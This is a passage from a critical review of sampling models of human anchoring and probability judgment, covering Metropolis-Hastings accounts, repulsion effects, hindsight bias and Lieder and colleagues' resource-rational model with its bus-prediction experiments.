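People judge probabilities fairly well when someone lists the possibilities for them, but worse when they have to think of the possibilities themselves. Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, suggest that this is because people think of only a few. There are often too many to go through. A doctor who considers just eight diseases, any of which can occur together, has 256 combinations to check. In the paper's model, people explore the possibilities with a Metropolis-Hastings chain.

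1. Start from a possibility that the question mentions. If it mentions none, start from a random one, with common possibilities more likely to come up.
2. Think of another possibility, usually one similar to the current one.
3. Move to it or stay, by the same rule as in the resource-rational model.
4. After a limited number of steps, give as the probability the share of steps spent on possibilities that fit the question.

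The answer is a tally of the whole chain, so the starting point can make it too high or too low. Suppose someone has to judge the probability that an unseen object in a room has a name beginning with C. The object has a 40% chance of being a chair, a 1% chance of being a cannon, and a 1% chance of being each of 59 other things, none of which begins with C. The right answer is 41%. Whichever object the person is thinking of, every other object is equally likely to come to mind next.

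If the question mentions a chair, the chain starts at the chair and accepts only one proposal in 40, because everything else is much less probable. After 20 steps, its average answer is about 80%. If the question mentions a cannon, the chain moves away at once, almost always to an object that doesn't begin with C, and may take a long time to reach the chair. Its average answer after 20 steps is about 15%. After 200 steps the two averages are 48% and 36%, and they continue to converge on 41%.

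Dasgupta and her co-authors tested this with 59 people online, who had 20 seconds for each question. Participants learned that a scene contained, say, a table, and judged the probability that it also contained an object beginning with C. Some questions gave typical examples (chair, computer, curtain), some gave unlikely ones (cannon, cow, canoe), and some gave none. The examples should not have affected the estimates, because every question also allowed any other object beginning with that letter. Typical examples raised the estimates and unlikely ones lowered them, and both effects were very unlikely to be due to chance. In a second experiment with 180 people, unlikely examples lowered the estimates again, but typical ones no longer raised them.

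Insufficient adjustment from a number can't easily explain the rise. Someone who starts from the probability of a chair and adjusts upwards may stop too early, but has no reason to go past the probability of all objects beginning with C. A theory in which examples only remind people of things they would have missed can't explain why mentioning a cannon lowers the estimate. In 2004, Steven Sloman and his co-workers offered a simpler explanation, that unlikely examples distract people from likely ones, and the chain is one way for this to happen.

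If people are sampling, both effects should grow when they have less time or attention. Dasgupta and colleagues gave 62 people five seconds per question and a bonus for speed, and had another 69 people remember three digits while they answered. The number of samples that best fitted the answers fell from 230 in the first experiment to 170 under time pressure and 110 with the digits. But the effects did not change consistently. Under time pressure, faster answers showed a larger effect of typical examples but not of unlikely ones, and the digits strengthened the effect of unlikely examples but not of typical ones. The fitted sample counts are also hard to interpret, because the number of unseen objects that people supposedly considered changed too, from six to three to two.

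### One chain for a choice, an estimate and a confidence rating

The psychologists Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater have argued that the brain works with samples and does not represent probabilities. One of the first models from their group, the Bayesian sampler, explains some biases without any starting point. In this model, a person who draws only a few samples moves the answer towards 50% because small samples can mislead. If the person begins by thinking every probability of rain equally likely, and all three samples of tomorrow's weather show rain, the best estimate is 80%, not 100%.

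The same correction can make two events together seem more probable than one of them alone. Suppose a person draws ten samples to judge event A, finds A in one of them, and corrects the estimate from 10% to 17%. Imagining A and B together is harder, so the person draws only two samples, finds the combination in neither, and corrects the estimate from 0% to 25%.

Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023), in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, combined this correction with a chain in which each sample depends on the one before. Their model covers the two-question procedure used in most anchoring experiments. For example, someone sees a cloud of dots, says whether there are more than 25, and then estimates how many there are.

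1. Start the chain at the comparison value, 25.
2. Draw values from the posterior for the number of dots, each usually close to the last.
3. Count the samples above 25 and those below, and stop when one side leads by a set margin.
4. Choose the side that leads, and base confidence on the share of samples on that side.
5. Give the last sample as the estimate.

Each sample takes a random amount of time, so the number of samples determines how long an answer takes on average. The main difference from the resource-rational model is in the third step, where the number of samples depends on what they turn out to be.

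This model links confidence to speed. With a margin of three, a person whose first three samples are all above 25 answers quickly, and every sample supports the answer. A person who needs seven samples, five above and two below, takes longer, and only 71% of the samples support the answer. Psychologists have long known that, within a given task, people are less confident in their slower answers, and that people who aim for accuracy are both slower and more confident than people who aim for speed. In this model, people who aim for accuracy set a wider margin. A search with a preset number of steps predicts no link between speed and confidence from one answer to the next.

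The model also explains why people give ranges that are too narrow. A person asked for a range with a 60% chance of containing the true number might draw five samples and report the second lowest and the second highest. On average, this range covers only a third of the posterior probability, even if the samples are independent. People are much better at judging the chance that a range proposed by someone else contains the answer. The model predicts this too, since judging a proposed range only requires counting the samples inside it.

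Zhu and colleagues aimed to match the direction of about twenty such effects, not their size, so the main argument for the model is its breadth rather than its accuracy on any one task. When Spicer, Li and colleagues extended the model to choices based on preference, its predictions corresponded closely to people's choices, but the leading models of such choices did better.

### Judgments pushed away from an anchor

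A comparison can also push a later estimate away from the reference point, the opposite of anchoring. In vision experiments, people who have judged which side of a reference line a cloud of dots is moving towards then report a direction too far from the line, an effect called repulsion. According to *Dissociating Sensory and Cognitive Biases in Human Perceptual Decision-Making*, it appeared when people had to make a fine distinction, between clockwise and anticlockwise of the line, but not when they only had to say whether the dots were moving towards the line or away from it. One explanation is that people judging a fine distinction give more weight to the visual signals that are most useful for it, and still do so when they estimate the direction.

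That explanation would not apply to questions of general knowledge. But Spicer, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual and Cognitive Judgments Show Both Anchoring and Repulsion*, found anchoring and repulsion in both perceptual and cognitive tasks, in two experiments with 200 adults in total. People's estimates moved toward distant comparison values and away from nearby ones. They concluded that none of the leading theories of either effect could explain both.

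The stopping rule of Zhu and his co-authors can produce repulsion, whereas a search that starts at the anchor and takes a preset number of steps can't, because its average estimate lies between the anchor and the posterior mean. Under their rule, the estimate is the last sample, which gives the winning side its margin, so it always falls on the side the person has chosen. Suppose the posterior for the number of dots has a mean of 26 and a standard deviation of 4, the comparison value is 25, and the margin is three. If the samples were independent, the person would choose "more than 25" about 77% of the time. Their average estimate would be 28.6 when they chose "more" and 22.1 when they chose "less". The overall average would be 27.1, which is further from 25 than the posterior mean is.

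In a chain that starts at 25, the pull of the starting point weakens this push. The starting point matters much more when the comparison value is far away. With a comparison value of 60, the first three samples fall below 60, so the search stops after three small steps and the estimate is far too high. The same rule therefore pushes estimates away from nearby comparison values and anchors them on distant ones.

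*Anchoring Revisited* had earlier found a sign of repulsion in knowledge questions. When the anchors were close to the true value, the usual effect reversed among people who gave the expected answer to the comparison, and appeared only among those who gave the unexpected one. But sorting people by their answers can produce such a reversal on its own, because people who think the Elbe is longer than 543 km will estimate above 543 km even if the comparison has not influenced them. A stricter test averages everyone's estimates, whichever answer they gave. In the dots example, sorting alone would leave that average at 26, whereas the stopping rule raises it to 27.1.

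The stopping rule also predicts that people compare a quantity with a distant value faster than with a near one, and Strack and Mussweiler's students did compare faster when the anchor was implausible. But they then took longer to give an estimate, which is hard to explain if the estimate is the last sample from the comparison. And three small steps from an anchor of 140 would leave an estimate of Gandhi's age at death far above the students' guesses. People may go on sampling after the comparison, or take larger steps when they start from an implausible anchor.

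### Remembering an earlier estimate

Distant anchors can also lose their influence. This happens in hindsight bias, in which people who have learned an answer remember their own earlier estimate as closer to it than it was. In a 2003 study by Hardt and Pohl, people answered questions such as how old Gandhi was when he died, and gave the lowest and highest answers they found plausible. A week later, they saw numbers they took to be other participants' estimates and tried to recall their own. Numbers further from their original estimates shifted their memories more, until the numbers became implausible and the bias shrank.

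*A Rational Account of Anchor Effects in Hindsight Bias* (Wilson, Arora and colleagues, 2021) treats recall as inference from two clues, a blurred memory and the number the person has just seen. This explains the anchor effects without a search.

1. Judge how likely the number is to come from a source that gives plausible answers, given how far it lies from the memory.
2. Work out the best estimate if the source is plausible, which is a weighted average of the memory and the number.
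3. Work out the best estimate if it isn't, which is almost exactly the memory.
4. Average the two, weighting each by its probability.

Suppose a person originally estimated 60 and remembers this correctly, but knows their memory could be off by about 10. Suppose also that numbers from plausible sources typically lie within about 10 of the estimate, numbers from implausible sources can lie 200 away, and the two kinds of source are equally common.

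| Distance between the number and the estimate | Probability that the source is plausible | Shift in the remembered estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 4.6 |
| 20 | 84% | 8.4 |
| 30 | 60% | 9.1 |
| 40 | 21% | 4.3 |
| 60 | 0.2% | 0.2 |

The predicted shift rises and then falls as the anchor becomes more extreme, as it did in the 2003 study. The model uses the same weighted average as the account in which the anchor serves as a clue, but its first step adds a way for people to trust a number less as it becomes less believable. Time plays no part in the model, so someone who thinks about the question for longer should be just as biased. In a search that takes a preset number of steps from the anchor, by contrast, bias keeps growing with the anchor's distance and shrinks with time.

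The evidence for this account is still thin. Wilson and colleagues ran no new experiment and compared only the general shape of their curve with the older data. In those data, numbers below the original estimate had a larger effect than numbers above it, and the model does not reproduce this asymmetry. The result also poses little problem for the resource-rational model, because a person recalling an estimate may start from a vague memory of it instead of the new number.

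In an older model of hindsight bias, by Pohl, Eisenhauer and Hardt, people build an estimate from items they sample from long-term memory. Seeing a number strengthens the items closest to it, so people sample those items more often the next time. The bias comes from what people sample, much as in selective accessibility, and not from where they start or when they stop. The model does not reproduce the effect of implausible numbers.

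### Whether the chain has to be Metropolis-Hastings

The results on probability judgments favour some kind of chain over independent samples. Dasgupta and her co-authors compared their model with importance sampling, in which people draw possibilities independently and then weight them by how well they fit. Under importance sampling, mentioning a cannon would add one more object beginning with C to the sample and should raise the estimate, but people's estimates fell.

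Repeated guesses provide similar evidence. In 2008, Vul and Pashler found that averaging several guesses by one person reduces the error, but by less than averaging guesses by different people. Dasgupta and her co-authors reproduced this by simulating 24 people who made seven guesses each, with each new chain starting where that person's last one had ended. If people started from the same anchor each time, as the simplest version of the resource-rational model implies, a person's second guess would be no more similar to their first than a guess by someone else with the same knowledge. But differences in knowledge between people could also make one person's guesses resemble each other, as with the repeated price guesses.

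In the same comparison, a chain that could jump to any possibility reproduced six of the seven biases that Dasgupta and her co-authors studied. The seventh, anchoring, appeared only in a chain that favored moves to nearby possibilities, because a chain with unrestricted jumps may linger at the anchor but not near it. The group's experiments did not test whether people favor such moves, since the answers were fitted with a chain that could jump anywhere.

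Zhu and his co-authors say that nearly all of their model's predictions require only an algorithm that takes small, dependent steps. Many algorithms do this, including the plain Metropolis-Hastings chain, which would therefore be enough for those predictions. The exception is the pattern in long series of estimates, where the plain chain does worse than a rival algorithm.

When people reproduce the length of a sound many times, the error in one answer predicts the errors in answers long afterwards. *The samplr package* (Castillo, Li and Sanborn, 2026) describes how Zhu and colleagues repeated this finding in 2022 and tried to match it with three algorithms. MC3, which runs several chains at once and occasionally lets them swap positions, did better than the plain chain and an algorithm that imitates a moving physical object. A swap can move the estimate a long way in one step.

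In another task, people say heights as if drawing them at random from a bag. They almost never give the same height twice in a row, whereas a plain Metropolis-Hastings chain repeats its value whenever it rejects a proposal. Castillo and other colleagues compared six sampling algorithms and an older model on this task. The best-fitting algorithm combines several chains with momentum, a tendency to keep moving in the same direction. People may avoid repeats because they think random sequences have few of them, so the task is weaker evidence about how people estimate.

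Bruckner, Nassar and colleagues (2025) still use a plain Metropolis-Hastings chain to model how children, adolescents and adults of different ages learn from uncertain evidence. In their game, a helicopter hidden by clouds drops bags, and players move a bucket along a line of 300 positions to catch them. A bag may land far away by chance or because the helicopter has moved. In the model, players draw a batch of samples of the helicopter's position and check whether the batch's average predicts the data much differently from their current belief. If it does, they adopt the average and draw another batch; otherwise, they discard the batch and stop.

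In the model, the mind can decide when to stop sampling without choosing the number of steps in advance. This stopping rule also explains why players sometimes leave the bucket where it was after seeing new evidence, which a preset number of random steps would seldom produce. Children and older adults leave it in place more often than young adults, and irrelevant cues influence them more. In the model, both differences arise if people with more mental resources draw larger batches. The model accounts for the biases with a Metropolis-Hastings chain, but this does not show that other chains would fail.

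Comparing such models is difficult because nobody can directly calculate how probable a person's answers are under each one. Castillo and colleagues explain that researchers instead simulate each model many times and see which simulations resemble the data on chosen measures, such as the average distance between successive answers, so the result depends on which measures they choose. Ordinary anchoring experiments provide few such measures because each person gives only one estimate per question, and the rival models' chains barely differ after a few small steps. Researchers might be able to tell the algorithms apart by asking each person for a long series of estimates after a single anchor, which would show how the anchor's influence fades from one answer to the next.

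## Whether one process fits the known findings

The main argument for the resource-rational model is that, according to Lieder and colleagues, it explains ten anchoring findings with a single process. People adjust too little from both provided and self-generated anchors, and they adjust less while memorising letters. The bias grows with the anchor's distance and with people's uncertainty, and it shrinks with knowledge. Warnings and payment for accuracy both increase adjustment from self-generated anchors, but not from provided ones. Payment does increase adjustment from provided anchors if people know in which direction to adjust, or if the anchor is implausible. Unlike some other sampling models, the resource-rational model can't explain repulsion or confidence ratings.

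Epley and Gilovich needed a second process to explain provided anchors, so a single model of both provided and self-generated anchors would be simpler. Its success depends on how closely its predictions match people's estimates, and on how many of its parameters Lieder and his co-authors chose in order to produce that match.

### Six questions and one free number

Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman first tested the model in 2012 on a study by Epley and Gilovich. In it, 54 people estimated six quantities, including the length of Mars's year and the freezing point of vodka, for which the self-generated anchors are 365 days and 32°F. Another group gave the range of values they found plausible for each quantity. Epley and Gilovich scored where the average estimate fell within that range, from 0 at the end nearest the anchor to 1 at the far end. A score below 0.5 meant people had adjusted too little.

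The simulation treated each person's posterior as a bell curve centred on the correct answer, with a 95% interval as wide as the plausible range. The random changes had a standard deviation of 10 in the question's units. The only number left to fit was the penalty for each adjustment relative to the penalty for error. With the best-fitting value, the model's six scores had a correlation of 0.95 with people's. The model also adjusted too little on the same five questions as people did, but not on the sixth.

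The weak point is the assumption that people's beliefs centre on the truth. Vodka freezes at about −20°F, but when Lieder and his co-authors later asked people online, the typical best guess was 3.7°F. Someone who starts at 32°F and searches as far as 3.7°F has covered only 54% of the distance to −20°F. If a simulation takes −20°F as this person's target, early stopping has to account for the other 46%, when the real cause is a mistaken belief about vodka's freezing point. The plausible ranges offered a better guide to what people believed, but the simulation used their widths and not their midpoints.

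### Asking people what they believe

The 2018 paper replaced this assumption with a survey. For each quantity, Lieder and colleagues asked 30 people online for the lowest and highest values it could realistically have, their best guess, and how confident they were that the range contained the truth. They turned each person's answers into a bell curve centred on the best guess. Someone who gives a range of 120°F to 200°F with 80% confidence, for example, gets a standard deviation of about 31°F, because 80% of a bell curve lies within 1.28 standard deviations of its middle. Everybody in the simulated experiment was then given the same posterior, defined by the median centre and the median standard deviation.

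Thirty people is a small sample for questions this hard. Chicago's population was estimated at 5 million for one simulation, 3 million for another and 2.7 million for a third, and the height of Everest at 15,400 feet for one and 23,750 for another. For Jacowitz and Kahneman's experiment, the survey's best guesses differed so much from the original students' that Lieder and his co-authors used the students' median unanchored estimates instead, and kept only the standard deviations from the survey.

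Questions with self-generated anchors raise a further difficulty. People who answer the survey's question about the boiling point of water on Everest probably think of 212°F too, so their best guesses may already lean towards it. The survey would then measure where people end up after adjusting from the anchor, but the model treats their guesses as the value they are adjusting towards.

Wrong beliefs can also look like anchoring, because researchers measure relative adjustment towards the correct value. For five questions from Epley and Gilovich's 2006 paper, the table shows how far people would seem to adjust if they simply reported the survey's best guess.

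| Question | Anchor | Typical best guess | Correct value | Apparent relative adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest recorded body temperature | 98.6°F | 86°F | 55.4°F | 29% |
| Freezing point of vodka | 32°F | 3.7°F | −20°F | 54% |
| Highest recorded body temperature | 98.6°F | 108°F | 115.7°F | 55% |
| Year of Washington's election | 1776 | 1786.5 | 1789 | 81% |
| Boiling point of water on Everest | 212°F | 158.8°F | 160°F | 102% |

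The average is 64%. People with these beliefs would therefore seem to adjust too little even if they never started from the anchor. The differences between questions are also large, so a model that includes the surveyed beliefs will predict some of the variation in people's answers whatever it assumes about the search.

### How close the simulations come

For each published experiment, Lieder and his co-authors fitted the average step size and the cost per adjustment, which determines the number of steps, to the average results. When an experiment had conditions with and without payment, a warning or letters to memorise, they fitted a separate cost for each condition but a single step size for all of them. In the table below, "fitted" means the simulation used numbers chosen to match the same data, and "carried over" means at least the number of steps came from other data.

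| Finding | Measure | Model | People | Source of the model's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provided anchors | average anchoring index | 53.2% | 48.5% | fitted |
| Self-generated anchors | average relative adjustment | 80.6% | 81.0% | fitted |
| Memory load | relative adjustment with letters | 83.5% | 72.2% | fitted |
| | relative adjustment without letters | 102.1% | 101.4% | fitted |
| Distance | estimates of the date of Attila's defeat | straight line | straight line | carried over |
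| Uncertainty | relation to the anchoring index | larger when less sure | larger when less sure | from the provided-anchor fit |
| Knowledge | effect of a high anchor on the less knowledgeable | 46 rises to 252 | estimate rises | fitted |
| | effect of a high anchor on the more knowledgeable | 185 falls to 163 | no bias | fitted |
| Payment, self-generated anchors | gain in relative adjustment | 12.7 points | 33.0 points | fitted |
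| Payment, provided anchors | gain in relative adjustment | −0.4 points | no reliable gain | carried over |
| Warning, self-generated anchors | gain in relative adjustment | 30 points | reliable gain | fitted |
| Warning, provided anchors | gain in relative adjustment | 12.5 points | no reliable gain | carried over |
| Known direction | drop in anchoring index when told the direction | 13.7% | 18.8% | fitted |
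| | drop in anchoring index with payment | 42% | 8% | fitted |
| | extra effect of payment when told the direction | 6.3% | 21% | fitted |
| Implausible anchors | extra adjustment with payment | 17.8 units, against 0.8 for plausible anchors | larger for implausible anchors | fitted |

A search can produce almost any average if the number and size of its steps are free, so the close match on the first two averages is not surprising. The differences between questions are more informative, because those two numbers can't reproduce the results of 15 or 19 questions one by one. The correlation between the model and people across questions was 0.62 for provided anchors and 0.61 for self-generated ones, so the model accounts for a little under 40% of the variation. Some of that probably comes from the surveyed beliefs. The best result is on memory load, where the model accounted for 93% of the variation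 in the size of the effect across seven questions. But even there, the letters reduced the model's average adjustment by 19 points and people's by 29.

The model's largest errors concern payment. In the simulation of Simmons and colleagues' main experiment, payment reduced anchoring about five times as much as it did in the experiment itself. The experiment was designed to find an extra effect of payment on people who knew which way to adjust, and the simulation produced less than a third of that effect. Lieder and colleagues write that their model "predicted the exact sizes of these effects a priori". This is too strong, because they fitted the simulation to the anchoring indices from that experiment and it still got the sizes wrong, though it got the direction of every effect right.

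The result on uncertainty is weaker than the table suggests. Across the 15 quantities, Lieder and his co-authors found a rank correlation of 0.59 between the model's anchoring index and the standard deviation of people's beliefs. But they compared standard deviations in feet, miles per hour and millions of people as if they were on one scale. If the question had asked for the height of Everest in miles, the standard deviation would have been 0.7 instead of 3,902, making it the smallest in the list instead of the second largest. Later in the paper, they say that comparing such standard deviations directly would be misleading. Jacowitz and Kahneman's correlation used people's ratings of their confidence, which don't have this problem.

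### Why payment should help less with provided anchors

In the resource-rational model, people adjust from provided anchors as well as from self-generated ones. But they know less about the quantities when the anchor is provided, and a wide posterior slows adjustment. Payment and warnings should therefore change their estimates less than they do with self-generated anchors.

Suppose payment makes everyone take nine steps instead of five. If each step leaves 80% of the bias, relative adjustment rises from 67% to 87%. If each step leaves 98%, it rises from 10% to 17%. People take four extra steps in both cases, but a small experiment might detect the gain of 20 points and miss the gain of 7. So failing to find an effect doesn't show that people took no extra steps.

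To simulate the warning experiment, Lieder and his co-authors fitted the number of adjustment steps to the questions with self-generated anchors and got 8 without a warning and 28 with one. When they used the same numbers for provided anchors, the warning raised the simulated relative adjustment from 6.9% to 19.4%, less than half the gain for self-generated anchors. The original experiment had only 48 people, so it could easily have missed an effect of that size.

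The payment simulation doesn't fit the explanation as well. The relative adjustment from provided anchors was 44.5% after five steps and 44.1% after nine. If each step covered the same small share of the remaining distance, and five steps covered 44% of the total, nine would cover about 65%. The result makes more sense if, on each question, the simulated search had either finished within five steps or hardly moved at all. The two simulations also imply different speeds of adjustment, since eight steps without a warning produced a relative adjustment of only 6.9% in the warning simulation. Four of the six provided-anchor questions in the warning experiment also appear in the payment experiment, so different questions are unlikely to be the main reason. The payment simulation used a step size fitted to Jacowitz and Kahneman's data, and the warning simulation used one fitted to its own self-generated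 anchors.

An apparent error may have lowered the figures in the warning simulation. The paper gives the correct number of babies born per day in the United States as 3,952,841, but that is roughly the number born in a year, and the daily number is nearer 11,000. If the simulation measured adjustment towards the larger number, relative adjustment on that question would be close to zero however many steps people took.

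The explanation also works only if people know less about the quantities with provided anchors than about those with self-generated ones. Lieder and his co-authors measured certainty by dividing the square of each best guess by the square of its standard deviation, so a higher score means more certainty. The median score was 21.0 for questions with self-generated anchors and 4.6 for those with provided ones. The difference is plausible, but the score depends on where a scale has its zero. The typical belief about vodka in this survey was −1.25°F with a standard deviation of 14.7°F, which scores about 0.007 in Fahrenheit but about 5 in Celsius. Years score very high because people count them from a date long before the events in question. Since the self-generated questions are mostly about years and temperatures, the score is a poor way to compare them with questions about heights and populations.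 Simmons and his co-authors collected better evidence for the same point, ratings in which people were surer which way to adjust from self-generated anchors than from provided ones.

### Five steps or a thousand

The fitted step sizes vary even more than the fitted numbers of steps, which range from 5 to 1,000.

| Data | Fitted number of steps | Fitted average step size |
|---|---|---|
| Provided anchors | 29 | 22.4 |
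| Self-generated anchors | 8 | 10.1 |
| Letters to memorise, or none | 14 or 60 | 11.7 |
| Knowledge of the United Nations | 17 | 488.2 |
| Self-generated anchors without or with payment | 5 or 9 | 18.0 |
| Known direction, without or with payment | 5 or 1,000 | 11.6 |
| Implausible anchors, without or with payment | 188 or 781 | 0.01 |

If one process produced all the findings, we would expect a person to search in roughly the same way on each quiz. A critic can therefore say that the model explains ten findings only because Lieder and his co-authors adjusted it separately for nearly every experiment. A change in the number of steps can also make up for a change in their size. Halving the size of a small step cuts the progress per try to about a quarter, so the search needs about four times as many steps to get equally far. Very large steps also make the search slow, because people reject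 most of them. The fits can't show that people stop at the right time either, because Lieder and his co-authors inferred the penalty for each step from the number of steps that fitted the data.

The number and size of steps that fit the data differ between experiments, and Lieder and colleagues give three replies. First, some of the variation reflects real differences in payment and mental load, as the theory requires. Second, much of the rest may be arbitrary, because the model needs a list of the values that people consider, and nobody knows how finely people divide the scale for each quantity. If we knew that, they think, a very similar number and size of steps might fit all the experiments. Third, they argue that the findings follow from the model's structure, whatever the exact numbers are.

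The second reply seems right about at least one extreme case. The simulations draw step sizes from a Poisson distribution, which produces only whole numbers. With an average step size of 0.01, about 99 proposals in 100 therefore change nothing, and the 188 and 781 steps contain only about two and eight real changes. Lieder and his co-authors attribute the tiny steps to the small quantities in this experiment. That explanation doesn't work, because the experiments with self-generated anchors also asked about years and temperatures, and their fitted steps were about a thousand times as large.

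The meaning of the step size, 22.4, is also unclear. According to an appendix, people move along a grid whose points are a twentieth of a standard deviation apart, and the step size counts grid points. The average step for provided anchors would then be 1.1 standard deviations. Taking 29 such steps would remove almost all of the bias from anchors like Jacowitz and Kahneman's, yet the simulation gave an anchoring index of 53%. The steps may instead be in the unit of the question, as they were in 2012, but then the size of the bias depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. People's beliefs about the tallest redwood had a standard deviation of 278 feet, so 29 steps of about 22 feet would remove only about a tenth of the bias. If the question were in metres, 29 steps of about 22 metres would remove more than half of it.

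The choice of unit also limits the third reply. Four of the findings follow from almost any short search, over a wide range of step sizes. People who stop early will be biased towards the anchor, and if a second task makes each step harder, they should take fewer steps. Telling people which way to adjust rules out the values on the wrong side, and an implausible anchor makes steps in the wrong direction easy to reject.

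The effects of uncertainty and knowledge, and the weaker effects of payment and warnings when the anchor is provided, don't follow so easily. The model predicts them only if uncertain people take steps that are small compared with the spread of their beliefs. If people scale their steps to their uncertainty, the prediction can reverse, because the same anchor then lies fewer steps from an uncertain person's best guess than from a confident person's. The model therefore predicts some of the findings, as Lieder and his co-authors claim, but about half of the ten depend on an assumption about step size that their experiments did not test.

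*Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment* (2008) reports five studies in which people adjusted less from precise anchors than from rounded ones. The proposed reason is that a precise number makes people think in finer units, so the same number of mental steps moves them a shorter distance from the anchor. If that is right, experimenters could test the model by varying the anchor's precision to change the step size, then checking whether the bias changes as predicted. But step size would then depend on the anchor as well as on what people know, and researchers who didn't measure it would have one more parameter to fit. People may also adjust less from a precise number because they treat it as a better clue to the answer.

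### Which findings count

The strength of the argument also depends on which ten findings were chosen. Four come from Epley and Gilovich's experiments on self-generated anchors, and at least two of these are now doubtful. The replications with several hundred people found no reliable effect of warnings, and most found no effect of memory load on self-generated anchors either. The results table in the 2018 paper puts time pressure and alcohol in the same row as load, although the simulation covers only load. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* later reported no effect of time pressure.

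The model could fit the new results as well as the old ones, since it would estimate the same number of adjustment steps for each condition. The failed replications therefore don't refute it, but for the same reason the original fits were never a severe test. Results would count against the theory only if people adjusted further with a load than without one.

Lieder and his co-authors mention Chapman and Johnson's result that the bias grows more slowly for absurd anchors, but they do not simulate it, and a preset number of steps doesn't produce it. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* reports that an anchor makes estimates far from it feel more extreme. The resource-rational model does not include this effect, because people in the model accept or reject a value by how probable it is, so how large the change looks should not matter.

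### Comparison with rival models

A good fit is stronger evidence when other theories fit worse. For the ten findings, Lieder and his co-authors compare their model with other theories only in words. They point out that neither Epley and Gilovich nor Simmons and his co-authors stated their theories precisely enough to predict numbers, and that no mathematical model of selective accessibility exists. This is a fair criticism and an advantage of the resource-rational model, but a vague theory can still be correct.

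Lieder and colleagues compared their model with others numerically on one of their own experiments, in which people predicted when a bus would leave. In the companion paper, they report that comparisons with other theories, including Epley and Gilovich's, gave strong evidence for rational adjustment. They leave the details to a technical report, *Testing models of anchoring and adjustment* (2017). The bus experiment suits this comparison because everyone learned about the buses from the same kind of examples, so the models did not have to rely on a survey of other people's beliefs. But the result concerns one task with self-generated anchors, and it does not show that the model fits the ten published findings better than other theories do.

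Two simple alternative models would make that test possible. In the first, people report their best guess and ignore the anchor. This model has no fitted numbers, and on questions with self-generated anchors it already predicts apparent under-adjustment. If the search improves on it only slightly, the correlation of 0.61 comes mostly from the survey. In the second, people treat the anchor as a clue and give it more weight when they are less sure. This model would need about as many fitted numbers as the search, and it also predicts that anchoring increases with uncertainty, without any assumption about step size. Lieder and his co-authors do not report either comparison, although their survey provides most of what is needed for both.

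## Whether the bias follows the costs of time and error

If people stop adjusting when another step is no longer worth its cost, their estimates should move further from the anchor when errors are costly and stay closer to it when time is costly. Lieder and his co-authors tested this in two experiments in 2018. They set both costs themselves instead of inferring them from people's answers, and they let people think for as long as they liked.

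### Predicting when the bus leaves

Lieder and colleagues asked people online to predict when a passenger would board a bus. In one scenario, Jacob takes the number 22 to work. The first bus leaves at 8:01 on average and the second at 8:21, and on some days Jacob misses the first. Participants saw examples from ten earlier days, made five practice predictions, and then made 20 more, learning the right answer after each. A timeline showed the timetable and the moment the passenger reached the stop, and participants clicked on the time they thought he would leave.

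Everyone learned about the buses from similar examples, so false beliefs were less of a problem than in a quiz. The delays came from distributions based on statistics about late buses in Great Britain.

For each prediction, participants could earn up to 100 points, worth one cent in the first experiment:

points = 100 − error cost × error − time cost × seconds taken

The error cost was either 0 or 10 points per unit of error, and the time cost was either 0 or 30 points per second. The score could not fall below zero. Each participant went through all four combinations in random order, with a different passenger and route each time. When there was a time cost, a falling red bar showed participants how many points they had lost.

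Thirty people took part in the first experiment. Lieder and his co-authors excluded six who had misunderstood the timeline or the costs, which left 24. Nobody gave these participants an anchor, so the experimenters had to infer one. They assumed that a person starts at an anchor and covers a share *s* of the distance to the actual departure time, which gives

prediction = (1 − *s*) × anchor + *s* × actual departure time

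They fitted a straight line to the predictions. Its slope is *s*, the relative adjustment, and dividing its intercept by 1 − *s* gives the anchor. Across all conditions, people seemed to start from a delay of about 7.5 minutes and cover 41% of the distance.

The second experiment had 60 participants, 43 of whom remained after exclusions. Before each prediction, participants said whether the passenger would leave before or after a given time. This anchor was three minutes after the scheduled departure of either the first or the second bus, and each anchor appeared ten times per scenario. Participants earned 10 points for a correct answer to this question and lost 100 for a wrong one. When they lost points for taking time, they had three seconds to answer it before the clock started.

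| Time cost per second | Error cost per unit | Relative adjustment, self-generated anchors | Relative adjustment, provided anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| 0 | 10 | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| 30 | 0 | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| 30 | 10 | 42.5% | 32.0% |

The margins of error range from 5 to 11 points. In both experiments, people adjusted most when only errors were costly, least when only time was costly, and by an intermediate amount otherwise, as the resource-rational model predicts. On average, charging for time reduced relative adjustment from 50.7% to 31.0% in the first experiment and from 37.2% to 28.2% in the second. Charging for errors raised it from 31.6% to 50.1% in the first and from 27.3% to 38.2% in the second. The paper's text gives the second rise as 31.2% to 34.2%, which does not match the averages of its four conditions. Chance is very unlikely to explain any of the four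 effects.

### What the slope measures

The calculation assumes that people move towards the actual departure time, but nobody could know that time because the experimenters drew it at random. At most, people could move towards the best prediction from the examples and the passenger's arrival time.

Suppose the passenger arrives early on half the days, when the best prediction is a delay of 5 minutes, and late on the other half, when it is 15 minutes. Suppose also that actual delays scatter around these predictions with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. A participant who always gives the best prediction makes no avoidable error. But a straight line fitted to this person's answers has a slope of

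variance of the best predictions ÷ variance of the actual delays = 25 ÷ (25 + 25) = 50%

The method of the bus experiments would make this person seem to start from 10 minutes, the average delay, and adjust only halfway. The slope measures how much of the variation in delays anyone could have predicted, and it would be below 100% even for a perfect forecaster.

Someone who stops short of the best prediction has an even lower slope. If they start from a fixed anchor and cover 80% of the distance to that prediction, the slope in this example is 80% of 50%, or 40%. In general, the slope is the share of the distance covered multiplied by the share of the variation that is predictable. Lieder and colleagues don't report the second number, so we can't tell from the table how far people adjusted in any one condition. In the first experiment, when time was free and errors were costly, people failed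 to cover 42% of the distance, but that could be due entirely to ignorance about buses.

Comparisons between conditions are more reliable. The predictable share depends on the buses, not the payments, and Lieder and his co-authors assigned the delay distributions to conditions at random. So the ratio between two slopes shows how much further people adjusted in one condition than in the other. If people in the first experiment adjusted fully when only errors were costly, they covered about 75% of the distance when both costs were zero (43.6 ÷ 57.8), 74% when both were high, and 34% when only time was costly. If they did not adjust fully in that condition, these percentages are lower, but their ratios are the same.

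### Starting points in the second experiment

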